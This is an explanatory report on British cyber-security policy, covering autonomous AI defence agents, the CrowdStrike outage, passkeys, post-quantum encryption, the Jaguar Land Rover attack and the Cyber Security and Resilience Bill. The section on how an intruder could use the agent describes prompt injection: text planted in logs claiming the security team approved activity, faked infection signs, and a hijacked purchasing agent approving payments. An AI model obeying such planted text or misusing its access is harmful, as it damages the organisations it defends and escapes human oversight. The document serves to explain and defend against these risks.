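### The CrowdStrike outage

A mistake by the American security company CrowdStrike showed how large those consequences can be. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. The file contained a rule that relied on 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted range. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

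CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many GP surgeries in England lost access to patient records. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, so technicians had to delete it from many of them by hand.

The update involved no AI agent and no attacker, but it would have scored badly on Chismon's framework because it reached millions of machines at once, could disable each of them completely and was hard to undo. CrowdStrike had thought the update predictable because an automatic check had approved the file, but the check contained an error. The company later promised to release such files in stages, so that a bad one would reach only a few customers at first.

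A blue agent in one hospital could not do damage on that scale, but thousands of agents using the same model might if they received the same false warning, because they could all make the same mistake within minutes. Cyber Shield could reduce this risk by having a few organisations act on a warning first, though the rest would go unprotected for longer.

### Can anyone prove that an action is safe?

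The hospital table relies on judgement, and the CrowdStrike engineers' judgement was wrong. Chismon therefore wants research into how to prove "deterministically" that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk. Such a proof would give the same answer every time and would not depend on a model's estimate of the risk.

ITPro reports two of his examples. The first is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route people use to connect to it. If so, an agent could safely close all the others. But logs cover only the past, and a year of them might not include the connection that engineers use when the main generator fails.

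Chismon's other idea avoids that problem by examining the program itself. AI might reverse-engineer a system (work out how it operates from the finished software) and identify every network connection it could make. Computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for every possible program. It can still be done for many programs, and a simple pump controller is much easier to analyse than a patient records system.

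Chismon promised a research agenda on these problems. It is probably the AI chapter that the NCSC added to its existing research problem book in October. He also wrote that organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in and protect them". The NCSC still took that view in November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best way to deal with agentic attacks, but that the programmes need to mature.

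### How an intruder could use the agent

An intruder can also cause an agent's errors deliberately. On 1 May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including the NCSC, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (announced by America's CISA, 2026). The text on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a phishing email could make an agent that monitors a mailbox download malware.

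Blue agents are especially exposed to this trick because they must read what intruders leave behind. An intruder can choose the name of a file or type any text into a username box, and the log will record it. The intruder might write that the security team has approved the activity and that the agent should close the alert. A language model might follow that text as an instruction, whereas ordinary software would just store it as data.

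The opposite trick could be just as harmful. An intruder who could not get into the blood laboratory's server might fake signs that it was infected, so that the hospital's own agent cut the server off and caused the disruption the intruder wanted.

An intruder could also take over the agent. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to approve payments and alter contracts. This triggers no alerts because the actions are logged as a trusted agent's normal work. A blue agent that could disable any account in a hospital would be even more useful to an attacker.

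The guidance recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. It also recommends temporary credentials, narrow limits on what each agent may do, and human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. People must decide in advance which actions those are, so that the agent can't decide for itself. For moderate risks, the guidance suggests approval by several agents, but if they all use the same model, the same hidden message might fool them all.

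Least privilege is hard to apply to a blue agent, which has to see almost everything and may need to act almost anywhere. Separating roles, as the guidance suggests, would partly solve this. One agent, the "Reader", could examine the logs but not change anything. It would send requests to an "Actuator", which could be an ordinary program that accepts only a short list of commands and refuses any that concern the laboratory. A hidden message might still deceive the Reader, but at worst it could trigger a command on the list. The guidance also advises preventing agents from altering logs, so investigators could find out what had happened.

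In August the NCSC added its own interim advice. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that it tells organisations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Human staff must therefore be ready to take over monitoring if a blue agent is halted, since an intruder could benefit from the shutdown.

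The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", yet less than four weeks after its publication Keast-Butler announced Cyber Shield, a national defence built on them. The two are compatible if the shield's agents start by giving advice and taking minor actions, since the guidance recommends giving agents more independence in stages. But an agent that makes significant changes to a power company's live systems would go well beyond what the NCSC now advises everyone else to do.

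### Speed or approval?

The case for letting agents act alone is that people respond too slowly. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) says an automated intrusion that goes from a first foothold to data theft in minutes leaves no time for people to respond unaided. It quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". The NCSC told organisations in July that attackers would soon be able to run every stage of an intrusion autonomously, Muncaster reported.

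Sceptics reply that fast attacks are not new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself to between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017, before today's AI agents existed. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The comparison is fair about speed but less so about flexibility, because WannaCry depended on one flaw and one patch stopped it, whereas an agent that fails with one method can try another.

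Not all AI attacks are that quick either. In AISI's test on a hardened network, the fastest successful run took more than five hours. A hospital that needed an hour to decide would have had time if something had raised the alarm early enough.

Neither side can be right about every action. The table illustrates this with another set of invented numbers, measuring harm in arbitrary units. It uses the agent whose findings are correct 46% of the time, and assumes that a person always decides correctly, but so slowly that 40% of real intruders finish first. It leaves out the harm done by isolating a machine that really is infected.

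| | Office laptop | Laboratory server |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from isolating it by mistake | 1 | 100 |
| Harm if a real intruder finishes | 50 | 100 |
| Average harm per alarm if the agent acts at once | 0.5 | 54 |
| Average harm per alarm if it waits for a person | 9.2 | 18.4 |

The agent should isolate the laptop immediately but ask a person before isolating the server. Asking would still be better even if every intruder finished before the person decided, because waiting would cause an average harm of 46, compared with 54 for acting at once. If 90% of the agent's findings were correct, however, it should isolate the server at once, because that would cause an average harm of 10, compared with 36 for waiting. On these assumptions, whether an agent should act alone on important systems depends mainly on its accuracy.

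The example understates how often people also make mistakes. An analyst who has to approve dozens of requests a day, nearly all of which look routine, may start approving them without reading them. The NCSC's August advice recognises an arrangement between full human control and none, in which the agent acts but a person watches and can step in. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop". It suits the laptop, where a mistake lasts minutes, but would be little use for a server where a mistake does its damage in the first few minutes.

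Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout combines the two positions. He told Professional Security that people will struggle to keep up with machine-speed attacks, but that in medical and industrial systems the wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". Roth prefers to reduce the number of urgent decisions. He wants organisations to remove every connection, feature and old password they can't justify, which leaves less for an intruder to attack or an agent to defend.

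### Who answers for a mistake

Chismon's rule that a person must answer for each action works for a few dozen decisions a day, but not for thousands. Krell suggests that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. The hospital's board could, for example, let the agent lock any non-clinical account for up to 30 minutes. The board would then answer for the policy, instead of an analyst answering for each lock. That seems fairer to the analyst, as long as the board understands how often the agent is wrong.

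According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an organisation should decide before it starts who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The Five Eyes guidance warns that blame is hard to trace when several agents each make part of a decision, so it calls for detailed records of the messages they exchange.

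Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Global Security Mag that liability should follow control. In his view, a hospital that gave an agent excessive powers would be responsible for negligence, while a developer would answer for defects it should have foreseen. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says that calling AI agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The same report says that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will probably include rules on disclosing AI incidents. Disclosure would help other hospitals avoid the same mistake, but would not settle who is liable for it.

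Contracts may instead decide who bears the loss, often in the supplier's favour. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million. A hospital would have less bargaining power than an airline. If a warning from the NCSC led the hospital's agent to disconnect the laboratory, the hospital would have to explain the delay to patients, although it had neither written the warning nor built the agent.

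## What businesses and the public were asked to do

Cyber Shield will take years to build, so Keast-Butler also asked for things that people could do at once. She wanted society to replace passwords with passkeys, adopt encryption that can resist quantum computers, build security into new technology, protect supply chains and make cyber security "ten times more urgent". The NCSC and ministers made more detailed requests. They want firms to earn a certificate called Cyber Essentials, ask their suppliers to earn one too, and join Early Warning, the NCSC's free alert service. All of this was still voluntary for most firms in December 2026.

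### Why passkeys resist phishing

A password is a secret that a person shares with a website, so anyone who tricks that person into typing it elsewhere can use it. A code sent by text message helps less than people expect, because a fake site can also ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds.

A passkey uses public key cryptography instead. When a customer creates one for her bank, her phone makes a new pair of keys, gives the bank the public key and keeps the private key. Logging in then takes four steps:

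1. The bank sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone asks the customer for her fingerprint, face or PIN, which never leaves the phone.
3. The phone signs the number with the private key.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

The phone also ties each passkey to one web address. If a criminal lures the customer to a perfect copy of the bank's site at a slightly different address, the phone finds no passkey for that address and signs nothing, even if she believes the site is real. A thief who steals the bank's login database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

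Passkeys have weaknesses. Many sites keep the old password as a backup, and criminals can still phish for it or persuade a help desk to reset the account. Malware on a computer can also steal the file that keeps someone logged in. techUK says Britain is recognised as a global leader in adopting passkeys, but gives no figure in its summary.

### Four common ways in

The argument for basic security is based partly on incidents the NCSC has handled. ITPro, citing the 2026 annual review, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes.

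| Route | What the intruder does | Basic defences |
|---|---|---|
| Public-facing applications | Exploits a flaw in a website or other system that faces the internet | Install updates quickly and take unneeded systems offline |
| Phishing | Tricks staff into giving away a password or running malware | Passkeys and email filters |
| Misused accounts | Logs in with a stolen, leaked or guessed password | Passkeys, and closing old accounts |
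| Remote services | Enters through tools that let staff or suppliers connect from elsewhere | Restrict who can connect, and update the tools |

The four routes overlap, since an intruder may phish for a password and then use it to log in remotely. Passkeys can help with three of them.

The 88% figure covers only incidents that the NCSC knows about, and some intruders exploit flaws that have no patch, so it is not the share of attacks that basic measures would have stopped. But techUK says that even state-linked intruders often used flaws that victims could already have patched.

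Cyber Essentials certifies that an organisation has five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, up-to-date software, limits on who can use which accounts, and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and for Cyber Essentials Plus an assessor also tests its systems. The rules have allowed 14 days to install important updates, which seems long if attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours.

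The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to get certified, so certification doesn't explain the whole difference. Horne, the head of the NCSC, calls certification a starting point and not the end goal, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

### Checking suppliers

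A company can secure its own network and still suffer when a criminal breaks into its payroll firm. Ministers therefore want large companies to use their buying power to improve their suppliers' security. The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) commits each signatory to register within two months for a tool that shows which of its suppliers hold Cyber Essentials certification. The accompanying *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* also requires the company's board to discuss an audit of the whole supply chain. The board can exempt a supplier only if it gets adequate assurance in some other way.

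The Ministry of Defence has gone further with its own suppliers, asking all of them to reach the first level of its certification scheme by 31 December 2026. This includes Cyber Essentials for business-critical systems, according to Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026). A small engineering firm that has ignored NCSC advice for years may well comply when the request comes from a customer that provides half its income.

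### Preparing for quantum computers

The NCSC wants large organisations to have a plan for replacing vulnerable encryption by 2028 and to finish the work by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In early December, the NCSC said organisations with valuable data or critical systems should complete their highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031.

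These dates matter even though no quantum computer can break today's encryption yet, because a spy can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a hospital sends a medical record with today's encryption in 2026, and the record must stay secret for 30 years, it is safe only if nobody builds a suitable quantum computer before 2056. Changing the encryption in 2031 protects only what the hospital sends after that. Passkeys also rely on mathematics that a quantum computer could break, but they are less urgent because a thief can't reuse an old login signature.

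On 30 November Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main new post-quantum standards. The company was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run but reported no practical way to break them. Experts quoted in Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* advised organisations to carry on switching to the new standards, since stopping would leave them with older methods that are easier for a quantum computer to break. One recommended combining several methods, so that an attacker would have to break them all. America's National Security Agency responded on 2 December by urging operators of sensitive government systems to begin the switch immediately.

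The United States has also brought forward its deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Britain has kept 2035, and Horne still recommends "a measured approach". That is reasonable for a typical small business, which will get most of the new encryption through ordinary updates to its browsers, phones and cloud services. But a power company whose equipment lasts 20 years has to consider the new encryption every time it buys equipment.

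### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, discovered intruders in its network on 31 August 2025 and shut down its systems to contain them. Its factories stopped for more than five weeks and began to restart in stages on 8 October. Production returned to normal around mid-November.

A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility for the JLR attack. JLR does not appear to have published how the intruders got in. Outsiders have suggested stolen passwords and a flaw in business software, but neither explanation is confirmed. The attack is therefore weaker evidence for passkeys or Cyber Essentials than its frequent use in speeches suggests, and outsiders cannot check the claim, made to reporters in May, that Cyber Shield would make such attacks much less likely.

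JLR spent £196 million dealing with the attack between July and September. Before tax and exceptional costs, including that £196 million, it lost £485 million in those three months, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. American tariffs contributed to the loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grew out of the insurance industry, put the total cost to Britain at about £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations and that JLR bore over half of the cost.

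Suppliers and local businesses bore most of the rest. A firm that makes parts for one carmaker can't easily sell them to another, so some suppliers cut hours or laid off staff. In late September the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to support the supply chain. The Office for National Statistics found that the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off GDP growth in September, when the economy shrank by 0.1%. Without that fall, the economy would probably have grown slightly.

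### Have the appeals worked?

Certification is growing from a low base. DSIT counted 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, including 15,185 at the Plus level. An organisation needs the standard certificate before it can get Plus, so the number of certified organisations is probably closer to 46,000. That equals about 3% of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, but the share of businesses certified is lower because the 46,000 includes charities and public bodies.

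The NCSC says certifications grew by almost 20% in a year. At that rate, they would take between 12 and 13 years to increase tenfold, which is one possible reading of "ten times more urgent". In November the government launched a £2.4 million fund that gives smaller firms 75% off a new certificate. At the 2025 price of about £320 for the smallest firms, the fund would cover the discount on around 10,000 certificates.

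The Cyber Resilience Pledge commits companies to steps that include making cyber security a board responsibility, training every director within three months and registering for Early Warning within one month. It was formally launched at 10 Downing Street on 7 July, according to the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* lists Marks & Spencer, Nationwide, ITV and Vodafone among the first 60 or so signatories. By September there were more than 140. Britain has roughly 8,000 companies with at least 250 employees, so nearly all of them have yet to sign. Some signatories, such as Microsoft, Cloudflare, Deloitte and Accenture, sell security products or advice.

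In the government's annual breaches survey for 2025/26, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, as had 65% of medium-sized firms and 69% of large ones, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) describes the overall level as fairly steady. The government's survey gave a higher figure, 50%, in 2024, but on 3 December the government called 43% a "record", as Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reported.

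The survey is also a poor test of whether appeals work, because it counts phishing emails that someone spotted and deleted along with serious break-ins, and a firm that improves its monitoring may report more attacks. Preparation is a better measure. In the 2025 survey, only 14% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. In *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* (2026), Chris Brown of the security company NCC Group still saw weaknesses in this area. A Make UK survey found that 30% of manufacturers had experienced an incident in their own business or supply chain within a year, and only half of those had a plan for responding to one.

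### Should security be compulsory?

Researchers at the think tank RUSI argue that Britain has relied too much on voluntary guidance and that the government should shape the market so that firms have a financial reason to be secure. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, Jarnecki (2025) questioned whether the country's strategy was working fast enough, citing a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents. The lower count of serious incidents in 2026 weakens that evidence, but the argument for financial incentives doesn't depend on it.

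A company may spend too little on security when others bear part of the loss from an attack. Suppose an attack on a carmaker would cause a £1.9 billion loss, roughly the size of JLR's, and the carmaker would bear £1 billion of it. In this invented example, better security would cost the carmaker £15 million a year and cut the annual chance of an attack from 3% to 2%. That would save the carmaker an average of £10 million a year, so it wouldn't buy the security. The country as a whole would save £19 million a year, so the spending would be worthwhile. More advice won't persuade a firm that has calculated this correctly. A government loan guarantee may make the problem worse if other companies start to expect one.

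Opponents of heavier rules also have good arguments. A company can pass an audit by collecting paperwork, and the engineers writing reports for a regulator should often be repairing the network instead. The cost is hardest on small firms. Rules can also overlap. Microsoft complained that a cloud provider might have to meet two sets of obligations for the same buildings, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Some members of the House of Lords worry about giving ministers too much power over private businesses.

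These objections apply more to detailed rules for everyone than to a few requirements for firms whose failure would hurt many others. They apply even less to the Ministry of Defence's approach, because a supplier that dislikes its terms can look for other customers.

The government is now making more of its requests compulsory. On 3 December it announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* says ministers thought it would be disproportionate to extend the ban to all private firms, but medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours. The measures still need legislation. The announcement also included £90 million to help smaller firms. Jarvis, the security minister, had promised the same sum for cyber resilience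 in April, so it may be the same money.

The ban might not deter many criminals. At a RUSI workshop in early 2025, some participants noted that most ransomware gangs attack whoever they can, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. A gang that scans the whole internet for a flaw may not check whether its victim is allowed to pay. Compulsory reporting seems more clearly useful, because it would show how many attacks now go unreported.

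### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The main compulsory measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025. It extends 2018 regulations that already cover health, energy, drinking water, transport and some digital services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* gives the thresholds for the groups the bill adds.

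| New group | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| Managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT | Some medium and large ones |
| Data centres | Those of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner |
| Large load controllers, which remotely control electrical appliances | Those controlling at least 300 MW |
| Critical suppliers | Those that regulators designate because their failure could disrupt the economy or society |

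These organisations would have to meet security standards and prepare for emergencies. After a significant incident, they would send a first notice to their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to warn affected customers. Fraudsters could imitate these warnings, since real ones may ask people to change their passwords.

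As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher (Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament*, 2025). Ministers could also order an organisation to take specific steps against a threat to national security, such as separating a high-risk network from the rest.

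In August the government proposed further powers over suppliers to essential services. These would let it block a purchase or have a product removed if a hostile state might use the product for spying or sabotage. NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026) reports that the cyber minister cited Keast-Butler's remarks on supply chains when she defended the plan in the Lords. The government was expected to revise the proposal. In October it tabled another amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent similar ones, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

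The Bill would not have covered JLR, because it leaves out manufacturers. It might have covered a company that ran JLR's computers. It also leaves out retailers such as Marks & Spencer and most of the public sector. In November the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the Bill's "scope is limited" and urged ministers to widen it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). A government cyber official had told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

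In early December the Bill was close to passing. The Lords had defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to respond on 7 December. Ministers still have to settle much of the detail in secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely. In September NCC Group expected the Bill to become law in early 2027 and the new rules to be fully in force by 2028–29. On that timetable, some of the new duties may take effect only after 2028, the year by which the NCSC expects AI-driven attacks on the country's infrastructure.
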